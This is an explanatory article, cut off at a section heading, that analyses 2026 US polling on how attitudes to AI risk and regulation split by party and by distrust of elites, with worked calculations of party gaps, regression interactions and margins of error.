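# How attitudes to AI risk divide along party and anti-elite lines

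## What it means for opinion on AI to divide along political lines

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) includes what people expect the technology to do, what limits they want on it, and whom they trust to set those limits. It divides along political lines when a person's politics helps to predict these views. In the United States, the obvious division is between supporters of the Democratic and Republican parties. Another is between people who think a self-serving elite holds power against the interests of ordinary people and people who do not, and this division need not match the one between the parties.

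Worry about AI is common in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A majority of that size could be spread evenly across the two parties or come mostly from one. The difference matters for lawmaking because a rule that only one party's voters want has little protection once the other party takes office.

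### Four attitudes that polls run together

"Concern about AI" covers at least four attitudes, and a person can hold any of them without the others, though news reports tend to treat them as one.

Perceived risk is the belief that AI is likely to do harm, and survey questions set very different thresholds for it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two national surveys, includes a question on whether AI will have a positive or negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, averaged people's agreement with four statements, one of which is that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, but thinks it may still hurt future generations, would give a positive answer to Annenberg's question and score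 partway up Bullock's scale.

Wanting rules is a preference about what government should do, and surveys measure it differently. Annenberg asks whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, so the answer depends partly on what government has already done. A person who wanted modest rules and then got them would move from "too little" to "about right" without changing their mind. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI development and about bans, such as a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 whether AI "requires regulation". It is easy to agree with that, and the people who do may have in mind anything from a labelling rule to a moratorium.

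Trust in a regulator is confidence that a particular body would make and enforce the rules well. The Pew Research Center, as Mahoning Matters reported, asked Americans how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Many people want rules on AI but have no particular regulator in mind. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reviews opinion research and describes general support for regulation alongside low to middling trust in both technology companies and governments. Balara (2025) likewise reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI but could not agree on who should regulate it.

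Pollsters also ask which party would handle AI better, and the results vary. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic lead in October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own party. Answers to this question mostly reflect party loyalty, so they are a poor guide to what people want done about AI.

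The four attitudes are correlated to a degree. Bullock and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 1,099 American adults and found a correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI down, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Perceived risk therefore accounts for 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in support. That leaves room for people to see danger but not want a slowdown, and for two parties to agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy.

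### Sorting and the party gap

The simplest measure of a partisan divide is the party gap: the share of one party's supporters who hold an opinion minus the share of the other party's supporters who hold it, in percentage points. With p(D) for the share among Democrats and p(R) for the share among Republicans,

G = p(D) − p(R)

In an imaginary country of 100 people, 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, 60 people want more rules on AI. If 30 Democrats and 30 Republicans want them, both shares are 60% and G is 0. If 45 Democrats and 15 Republicans want them, the shares are 90% and 30%, and G is 60 points. A pollster who publishes only the national total would report 60% in both cases.

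The gap translates into a correlation between party and opinion. In the divided country 45 Democrats want more rules and 5 do not, against 15 and 35 among Republicans, and the formula for two yes-or-no traits gives

(45 × 35 − 5 × 15) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) ≈ 0.61

In the even country it gives 0. The same difference appears when someone tries to guess strangers' opinions. Without knowing a person's party, the guesser does best by always guessing "wants more rules", which is right for 60 people out of 100. Learning each person's party raises that to 80 in the divided country but leaves it at 60 in the even country.

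Partisan sorting is the process by which opinion comes to match party membership, so that party predicts opinion better than before. It turns the even country into the divided one, and it can happen in two ways. Fifteen Democrats who opposed more rules might start to support them while fifteen Republicans who supported them start to oppose them, perhaps because each group picked up a party cue, a signal from its leaders about which position to take. Or those thirty people might keep their views on AI and change party instead. The totals are the same either way, so telling the two apart takes repeat interviews with the same people, which Annenberg conducted with 1,241 of its respondents in 2026.

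Neither route makes anyone's view more extreme. If all 60 supporters in the even country moved from "somewhat" to "strongly" in favour, and all 40 opponents moved from "somewhat" to "strongly" opposed, opinion would be more polarized but the party gap would still be 0.

Political scientists have argued for years about which of these happened to American voters. In *The Partisan Sort*, Levendusky holds that since the 1970s, when both parties had strong liberal and conservative wings, most people have regrouped by party without becoming more extreme. He attributes this to leaders presenting politics in polarized terms. Morris Fiorina agrees, and adds that the middle still exists after sorting, but neither party welcomes it. *What If the Pundits Are Right After All* (Government Executive, 2013) counters that sorting and polarization are two sides of one phenomenon, because voters became more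 polarized as they became better sorted. Whoever is right about the history, the distinction matters for AI. In the sorted country above, the 15 Republicans who want more rules are still there, and a politician can still appeal to them.

Majorities of both parties can also want the same thing despite a wide gap between them. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. Surveys measure gaps between parties less precisely than totals. Annenberg's margin of error is about 3.5 points for the whole sample but roughly 7 for the gap between its 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. A rise in the gap from 22 to 26 points between two such polls would not be evidence that opinion was sorting by party.

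### Distrust of elites as a second line of division

Politics can divide a public in ways other than by party. In *American Politics in Two Dimensions*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues argue that many Americans see politics less as left against right than as the people against a corrupt establishment. In the summer of 2019 they asked a sample of 2,000 American adults how strongly they agreed or disagreed with eight statements. One was "Official government accounts of events cannot be trusted", and another placed the opinion of ordinary people above that of experts and politicians. Respondents also reported their party, their ideology and their feelings about both parties.

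The team then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding sets of answers that rise and fall together. It produced two sets, with the party and ideology questions in one and the eight statements in the other. When the team allowed the two sets to correlate, the correlation was 0.066, so knowing an American's party was almost no help in predicting how much they distrusted the establishment. A new sample of 2,023 adults in March 2020 produced the same structure. The scale is a little broader than anti-elite attitudes, since four of its eight statements, the ones with the most weight, concern secret control or hidden plots. Uscinski and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they reran the analysis without those four.

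Researchers who compare countries usually study populism, which they define as holding three views at once: hostility to elites, a belief that ordinary people should decide, and a picture of politics as good against evil. Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino (2021), in *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power*, examined items measuring these views in election surveys from 30 countries, such as "Most politicians do not care about the people". High scorers tended to vote for populist parties in opposition, but where populists governed, high scorers were less likely to vote for them. Jungkunz and colleagues blame the wording, which mentions only politicians, while supporters of a populist government may have moved their anger on to journalists, academics, bureaucrats or business leaders. Leaders such as Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán went on attacking elites in office,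 which counts against the alternative explanation that victory simply satisfied those voters. In a study of AI attitudes conducted while Trump is in the White House, a scale about politicians could easily miss a Republican who is hostile to technology executives or civil servants.

*Recalibrating populism measurement tools* also reports that the same international items predict support for right-wing populist parties in the West but are poor at identifying supporters of left-wing ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Populist Attitudes Scales* (2020) advises against using most existing scales to compare countries. A low score is also ambiguous, because a person who rejects every anti-elite statement may still not want experts in charge. Earlier research shows that elitism is not simply the opposite of populism. Building on that research in *Backlash among the dominant*, Spruyt, Caluwaerts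 and colleagues (2025) measured support for elitism in four European countries with items such as "Ordinary people don't have the necessary knowledge to determine policies".

To find out whether a split over AI follows party, distrust of elites or some mixture, a researcher can put both in one regression, an equation that estimates how much each trait adds to an outcome while holding the others fixed:

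support for rules = a + b × Democrat + c × distrust + d × (Democrat × distrust)

Here "Democrat" is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, and "distrust" is 1 for people high on an anti-elite scale and 0 for everyone else. So b is the party gap among people with low distrust, c is the change associated with distrust among Republicans, and d is how much that change differs among Democrats. Suppose the invented country splits into four equal groups. Three different patterns all give a national total of 60%.

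| Share wanting more rules | Republicans, low distrust | Republicans, high distrust | Democrats, low distrust | Democrats, high distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only party matters | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Only distrust matters | 45% | 75% | 45% | 75% |
| Distrust works differently in each party | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

When only party matters, b is 60 points and c and d are 0. When only distrust matters, c is 30 points and b and d are 0. In the last row, b is 0, c is −20 and d is 40, so the parties agree among people with little distrust and differ by 40 points among people with a lot of it. A researcher who left out the party × distrust term would wrongly estimate the effect of distrust in the last row as zero, because distrust raises support by 20 points among Democrats and lowers it by 20 among Republicans.

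Uscinski and colleagues used a term of this kind to study feelings about politicians. The more anti-establishment a person was, the less their left–right position affected their rating of Donald Trump or Joe Biden. They also propose that a politician can pull anti-establishment voters towards the left or right by using anti-establishment rhetoric, though they call their evidence suggestive. If they are right, the left–right and anti-establishment divisions, which cut across each other today, could later align.

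### Which elite people distrust

The last row of the table is a realistic possibility because "the elite" has no fixed membership. Spruyt and colleagues treat "the people" and "the elite" as flexible labels defined by their opposition to each other. The American data support this. People high on the anti-establishment scale were more likely to believe that the richest one percent control the government and the economy, and that a "deep state" operates in secret inside the government. But the first belief leaned left and the second leaned right.

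In debates about AI, the elite could be the companies that build the systems, the officials who would regulate them, or the experts who warn about them. Distrust of the companies is a reason to want rules, distrust of the regulators is a reason to oppose them, and distrust of the experts may lead a person to discount their warnings. Some people distrust AI as a whole and see it as an elite project to resist, which the writer Jasmine Sun calls AI populism.

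Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government and trust in AI companies separately, and found that they were related to support for slowing AI down in opposite ways. With trust in companies held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation (the usual unit for how widely answers spread) in trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for a slowdown. With trust in government held fixed, the same rise in trust in companies went with 0.27 less. Without these adjustments, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05), because people who trusted governments also tended to trust the companies and the technology, and the two opposite effects roughly cancelled. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the measure reflects belief in their competence as much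 as trust in their motives.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either governments or technology firms. The difference probably lies in what they asked. A person can agree that AI requires regulation without trusting either, but when asked about a slowdown or a ban, they have to choose between leaving the companies alone and giving officials strong power over them.

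Distrust of companies can also unite voters who agree on little else. *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey report on Britain, tested several ways of presenting AI regulation. Only reining in the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green voters on the left and voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative.

### Safety rules and content moderation

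How people feel about regulators also depends on what they imagine the regulators doing. AI safety rules, such as requirements for testing before release, incident reports and limits on training, are meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A strict example, included in the survey that Bullock and colleagues used, is a global ban on data centres large enough to train systems smarter than humans. In content moderation, a platform or an AI developer decides which speech or outputs to remove, limit or refuse. For example, a chatbot might decline to write a mocking poem about a politician.

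Somebody can want the data-centre ban and resent the chatbot's refusal, or the reverse. But the two issues sometimes overlap. A law requiring developers to stop their models from explaining how to make a nerve agent is a safety rule, and a developer would comply by making the model refuse to answer. A voter who already suspects officials of policing opinion could see that law as another restriction on speech. If a survey question mentions only "regulating AI", respondents must decide for themselves which kind of restriction it means.

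## How far apart Democrats and Republicans are on AI, question by question

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the most useful American figures, because it asked mostly the same people twice in 2026 how much government has done to regulate AI. It interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Annenberg counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

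| Government has done… | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Too little, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| About the right amount, February–March | 13% | 38% | −25 |
| About the right amount, June–July | 12% | 31% | −19 |
| Too much, February–March | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| Too much, June–July | 8% | 9% | −1 |

Fewer than one in ten people in either party think the government has gone too far in regulating AI. Nearly all of the gap between the parties comes from Republicans who are content with the current amount of regulation, which is a natural attitude when the president is a Republican.

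### How precise the gap is

Weighting a survey to match the population makes it behave like a smaller survey. The design effect measures this loss. Annenberg's is 1.67, so its 1,320 summer interviews carry about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample. For the gap between two parties, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(1.67 × [p(D)(1 − p(D))/n(D) + p(R)(1 − p(R))/n(R)])

where n(D) and n(R) are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans in the sample. For the summer survey this gives

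1.96 × √(1.67 × [0.80 × 0.20/643 + 0.58 × 0.42/515]) ≈ 0.068

or the roughly 7 points mentioned earlier, and the spring survey gives the same to the nearest point. The true gap in the summer could plausibly have been as small as 15 points or as large as 29.

The change in the gap is even less certain. If the two surveys had interviewed different people, the 2-point narrowing would have a margin of error of almost 10 points. The actual margin is smaller because 1,241 people answered both surveys, which cancels out some of the sampling error. When Annenberg follows the same people, its margin for the change in the national total falls by about a fifth, from 4.7 points to 3.7. A similar reduction would leave a margin of about 8 points on the change in the gap, so the two surveys provide no evidence that the parties are converging or drifting apart.

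The share saying "too little" rose in both parties over those four months, by 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. Neither rise is larger than its margin of error, but if opinion had been dividing by party, one would expect the two shares to move in opposite directions, or at least the Democratic share to rise more than the Republican one.

A cross-party majority, meaning majority support in each main party, could survive a wider gap than this one. With Democrats at 80%, Republican support would fall below half only if the gap passed 30 points. The Republican figure of 58% in the summer has a margin of between 5 and 6 points, so it is safely a majority. The spring figure of 53% was less certain, since the true figure could have been anywhere from 47% to 59%. The press release on the spring survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*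 (2026), still reported majorities in both parties, and the summer survey supported this.

### Where the "lack of polarization" comes from

The same release said AI regulation stood out for its "relative lack of polarization". That phrase refers to a different question from the one with the 24-point gap. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Donald Trump beat in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The others were 79 points on helping middle-class families, 76 each on health care, immigration and inflation, 75 on the economy, 74 on Venezuela and 66 on the price of prescription drugs.

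It is fair to compare those eight numbers with one another because the question is the same each time. But the gap on AI is only one point smaller than the gap on drug prices, far less than the margin of error. The release compared AI with immigration, inflation and the economy but left out drug prices. It suggested the narrower gap on AI may reflect how new AI is as a political issue. Drug prices have been a campaign issue for decades and produced practically the same gap, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. Better evidence for the novelty explanation is that 24% of respondents thought Harris and Trump would have handled AI regulation about the same, compared with 19% for drug prices and 7% for immigration.

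The 22- or 24-point partisan gap on whether the government has done "too little" about AI can't fairly be compared with the gaps of about 75 points on other issues, because they come from different kinds of question. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says that the partisan gap on almost any other issue is between 65 and 76 points, and that on AI regulation it shrinks "to almost nothing". But the 65 is the gap for AI itself on the Harris question, as the article reports some paragraphs later. People answering that question are mostly choosing between two politicians, so a gap of 60 points or more would be expected on nearly any subject. To find out whether demand for AI rules is unusually nonpartisan, a pollster would have to ask whether the government has done too little about immigration or drug prices, in the same survey and with the same three answers.

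Matt Levendusky, whose work on sorting appeared above, called the lack of polarization on AI "particularly striking" given how divided Americans are on almost everything else. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) likewise describes AI as "not a polarized issue", while noting that the parties differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Both judgements are right in the sense that the parties have not taken opposite sides, but party still helps predict a person's view.

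### What people expect AI to do

Democrats and Republicans are much closer on how AI will affect the country than on what government should do about it. In the summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. The 5-point gap is smaller than its 7-point margin of error, so the parties may not differ on this question. About a third of each party expected the good and bad effects to be equal.

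Gaps appear when the question concerns an issue the parties already argue about. On environmental protection, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points on jobs, 13 on education, 12 on the accuracy of online news, and 9 each on privacy and children's safety online. On medical research, which Annenberg asked about only in the spring, 57% of each party expected a positive effect.

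A gap this small can change depending on how people are sorted into parties. Annenberg has published the same spring interviews twice, with slightly different party groupings. The May report has 115 independents and puts the share expecting a negative impact at 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans, a gap of 12 points. The August report has 162 independents, and the shares are 45% and 38%, a gap of 7 points. The regulation figures for the two parties are the same in both reports, but the share of independents saying "too little" is 72% in the May report and 61% in the August one.

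Views on regulation vary with these expectations. In the spring, the share saying "too little" rose from 43% among people who expected a very positive impact to 83% among those who expected a very negative one. But differences in expectations account for only about 5 points of the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. If people with the same expectations gave the same answer on regulation whatever their party, 68% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans would have said "too little". This estimate applies the rate for each level of expectation to each party's mix of expectations in the May report, leaving out those who were unsure. The other 19 points or so lie between Democrats and Republicans who expect much the same from AI but disagree about whether government is doing enough.

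### Speed and human control

In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, a gap of 22 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points for the whole sample.

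Yet the same respondents hardly differed by party on the goal of keeping AI under human control. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to do this, and Labow describes the shares of Democrats and Republicans as similar. Similar shares of each party also gave that rating to protecting workers and promoting innovation, although only about half of adults rated innovation that highly. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that the environment mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans. The parties probably agree on human control largely because supporting it commits nobody to a particular law, and it is hard to imagine a party campaigning against it.

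YouGov found far less division over speed. In its poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. The national total, 65%, was almost identical to AP-NORC's. Two polls aren't enough to show why the party gaps differ. One possible reason is that by October Trump had publicly pushed back against slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. Another is that the two organisations recruit their respondents differently.

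The share answering "too fast" also varies between polls. YouGov got 71% when it asked a similar question three weeks earlier, so a small change in wording or a few weeks of news moved the total by more than the party gap in its later poll. Blue Rose Research (2026) got 57% in a March online survey of 6,594 people, with 15% choosing "not sure".

### Asking about regulation in four ways

Four pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether they wanted more regulation of AI, and the party gap ranged from 13 points to 29.

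The widest gap, 29 points, is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March. It asked whether or not the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, with no middle answer, and 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said it was not. In early October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters found 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour of stricter government regulation, a gap of 19 points, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The narrowest gap, 13 points, is in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

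Republican support stayed between 58% and 61%, except for 53% in Annenberg's spring survey. Democratic support ranged from 74% to 88%, which accounts for most of the difference between the polls. It was highest when Quinnipiac asked people to judge what the government was doing, and lowest when Navigator asked what they wanted. Democrats seem more willing to fault Trump's government than to call for more rules in general, but this is only a plausible reading because the four polls also differed in date, sample and method.

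The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or not taking them seriously at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

### Other effects of wording

Offering a middle option in a poll can greatly change the level of worry about AI with little effect on the gap between Democrats and Republicans. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm. Annenberg let people answer that good and bad effects would balance, and in the summer 35% chose that option while only 39% expected a negative impact. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, because Quinnipiac's concerns daily life and Annenberg's the country, but the party gaps are almost the same, at 7 points and 5 points respectively. A headline such as ABC News' *Most Americans say AI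 is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) is therefore a poor guide to how many people would choose "some of both".

The size of the gap depends on which answers are counted. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four levels of concern about AI, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned", a gap of 21 points. When the "somewhat concerned" are included, the shares rise to 89% and 78%, and the gap falls to 11 points. A writer could therefore use the same table to suggest either a party divide or a consensus.

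Support for regulation also shifts when the question states a purpose. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that in August 2025, 68% of Americans thought the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% to ensure economic stability. The wording of other questions makes the answers hard to interpret. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" removes one of the main reasons a voter might object, that the other party would run the agency. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reported a survey for the Rainey Center in which 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter who cares about jobs but not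 about AI rules could say yes to that question.

### Sponsors

A sponsor's politics seems to make little difference to the national total. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up 6 points since December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, whose polls tend to favour Republicans, put support for regulation at nearly two-thirds of voters in September.

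Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 2,830 likely voters in January for a poll of House districts. Its *New Polling* (2026) presents the results alongside a call for "AI legislation now" from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. It reports that voters in battleground Senate races were more likely to be concerned about AI's risks (55%) than excited about its potential growth (19%). Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately and found that 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

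A forced choice between safety and innovation can make the parties look very much alike. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page release that names no sponsor, reports that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters. Neither term is defined, so respondents may have taken "safety" to mean anything from protecting children online to preventing human extinction. The same respondents were much further apart on Trump's handling of AI policy, with 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approving.

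### The questions in order

The table ranks the main questions by the size of the gap between the parties, regardless of which party's figure is higher. Most single-poll gaps are uncertain by several points in either direction, so the order of neighbouring rows means little.

| Answer | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg, Feb–Mar | 73% | 8% | 65 |
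| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, Sept | 4% | 40% | −36 |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac, March | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov, Sept | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, Sept | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI will harm environmental protection | Annenberg, June–July | 58% | 37% | 21 |
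| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac, March | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Want stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, Oct | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Want more regulation | Navigator, Oct | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI will harm children's safety online | Annenberg, June–July | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sept | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg, June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
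| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Highly important to keep AI under human control | AP-NORC, Sept | about 8 in 10 overall | similar | near 0 |

Democrats and Republicans differ most, by a wide margin, on questions that name a politician. The next largest gaps are on questions that ask people to judge the government or that measure strong feeling. Some of the smallest gaps are on broad expectations and on goals that hardly anyone opposes. The two questions about speed are eight rows apart in the table, which shows how much a single poll can mislead.

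When poll questions don't name politicians, Republicans differ most clearly from Democrats in how strongly they feel about AI. Fewer than a third of Republicans answered "very serious" in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and fewer than a third told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, compared with about half of Democrats in each poll. Most Republicans want more rules on AI, but a politician who ignored them would face less anger than one who ignored Democrats.

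## How party leaders and control of government move opinion on AI

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats that the US government could regulate AI. By February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans. The figures below show the share with little or no confidence. They come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a report on a survey of 5,119 adults. Pew's party figures, like Annenberg's, include independents who lean towards that party.

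| Little or no confidence in… | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | 70% | 54% | −16 |
| US government to regulate AI effectively, 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 60% | 59% | −1 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 |

The national totals barely reflect this. The share doubting the government rose from 62% to 67%, and the share doubting companies was 59% both times. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* likewise reported that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, a view largely unchanged since 2023.

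At least three things could make opinion move like this. People may follow party cues, taking up the positions of leaders they support. They may distrust any government the other party runs. Or they may come to think of AI as one party's issue and rely on that party to handle it.

These explanations predict different results. If people follow their party leaders' cues, their views on AI itself, such as how worrying it is, should move towards what those leaders have said. If they distrust the other party's government, their confidence in government should swing whenever the presidency passes to the other party, while their views on AI stay much the same. If one party owns the issue, it should lead when pollsters ask which party would handle AI better, partly because of support from people outside the party.

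### When the other party runs the government

Pew's government figures are simpler when respondents are grouped into the president's party and the other party. Under Biden, 54% of the president's party and 70% of the other party had little or no confidence, a gap of 16 points. Under Trump, the shares were 61% and 74%, a gap of 13 points.

The same four numbers give an estimate of three separate effects:

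- backing the party out of power: [(70 − 54) + (74 − 61)] / 2 = 14.5 points
- the passage of two years: [(61 + 74) − (70 + 54)] / 2 = 5.5 points
- being a Democrat: [(54 + 74) − (70 + 61)] / 2 = −1.5 points

On this reading, doubt grew by 5 or 6 points among all respondents, backing the losing side added another 14 or 15, and party itself made almost no difference. Two surveys can't prove that the presidency was the cause, because anything else that pushed the parties in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026 would produce the same numbers.

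A change in AI is a less likely cause. The technology did change, and Pew found that the share of adults using chatbots rose from a third to about half over the same period. But news about AI reaches both parties and would normally push them the same way. Both parties moved towards regulation after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 (524 people) and again in 2023 (504). Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap halved from 32 points to 16 under the same president. Hatz and colleagues note that other events in those months may have contributed, and local officials are not typical voters.

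The officials also disagreed more about policy than about what AI would do. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations on most risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of many measures, from auditing hiring software to raising corporate taxes. Annenberg found the same pattern among the public in 2026. The parties therefore already disagreed about AI policy before Trump returned to office, probably because they disagree about regulation in general.

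Control of government also affects which regulators people trust. Pew surveyed 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats trusted a foreign regulator more than their own country, so they can't simply have lost faith in regulation. 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI effectively.

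Some of this may be a fair judgement of policy. Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 with new standards for AI safety, the European Parliament approved a broad AI law in 2024, and Trump has mostly opposed strict rules. A Democrat who wants rules has good reason to trust the EU more than the US government. Policy doesn't explain Republican opinion as well. In the spring survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), just over half of Republicans still thought the government had done too little, yet Pew's survey, taken at about the same time, found that Republican confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had gone up.

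### Concern about AI and trust in the companies

Distrust of the other party's government can't explain all of Pew's findings, because some opinions that have little to do with government also changed. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share who were more concerned fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

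The two parties probably reached that tie for different reasons. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president, so Trump can't have caused most of the increase. The Republican share fell nine points between 2023 and June 2025, a period that includes the return to office of Trump, who has championed AI. Republicans may have been taking a cue from him, or they may have been getting used to the technology. The tie may have come as Democrats were overtaking Republicans in concern. Polls by YouGov and AP-NORC in September 2026 found Democrats considerably more worried than Republicans, although they asked different questions.

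Trust in AI companies is even harder to explain by which party controls the government. Republicans and Democrats had similar levels of trust in the companies in 2024 but were 12 points apart two years later. By then the largest technology firms had visibly aligned themselves with the new administration, and some of their executives had attended Trump's inauguration.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of 100 well-known companies by reputation, shows a growing partisan gap for several technology firms. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. In a separate question, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Democrats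 now had "almost no favorable view" of such companies, a much stronger claim than these results support.

The scores of single companies are less precise than the size of the poll suggests. According to the methodology published by Axios (2026), Harris interviewed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March, but each person rated only three companies, and about 325 people rated any one of them. If 150 of those belong to each party, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the gap is

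1.96 × 20 × √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 4.5 points

Chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise in OpenAI's party gap, but small differences between companies mean little. Harris also changed its formula in 2026, adding a measure of relevance and removing measures such as innovation and good causes. It found that the new formula changed companies' overall scores by an average of only 0.1 points. This suggests the change had little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the party gaps are comparable with the earlier ones.

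Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a gap of 1 point. Earlier in the year it had refused to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A company that quarrelled with Trump had no Republican advantage, which suggests people were partly judging companies by whose side they seemed to be on. But Harris had not included Anthropic before 2026, so there is no earlier gap to compare, and some people interviewed in February may not have heard of the quarrel.

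### How party cues work, and the experiments on them

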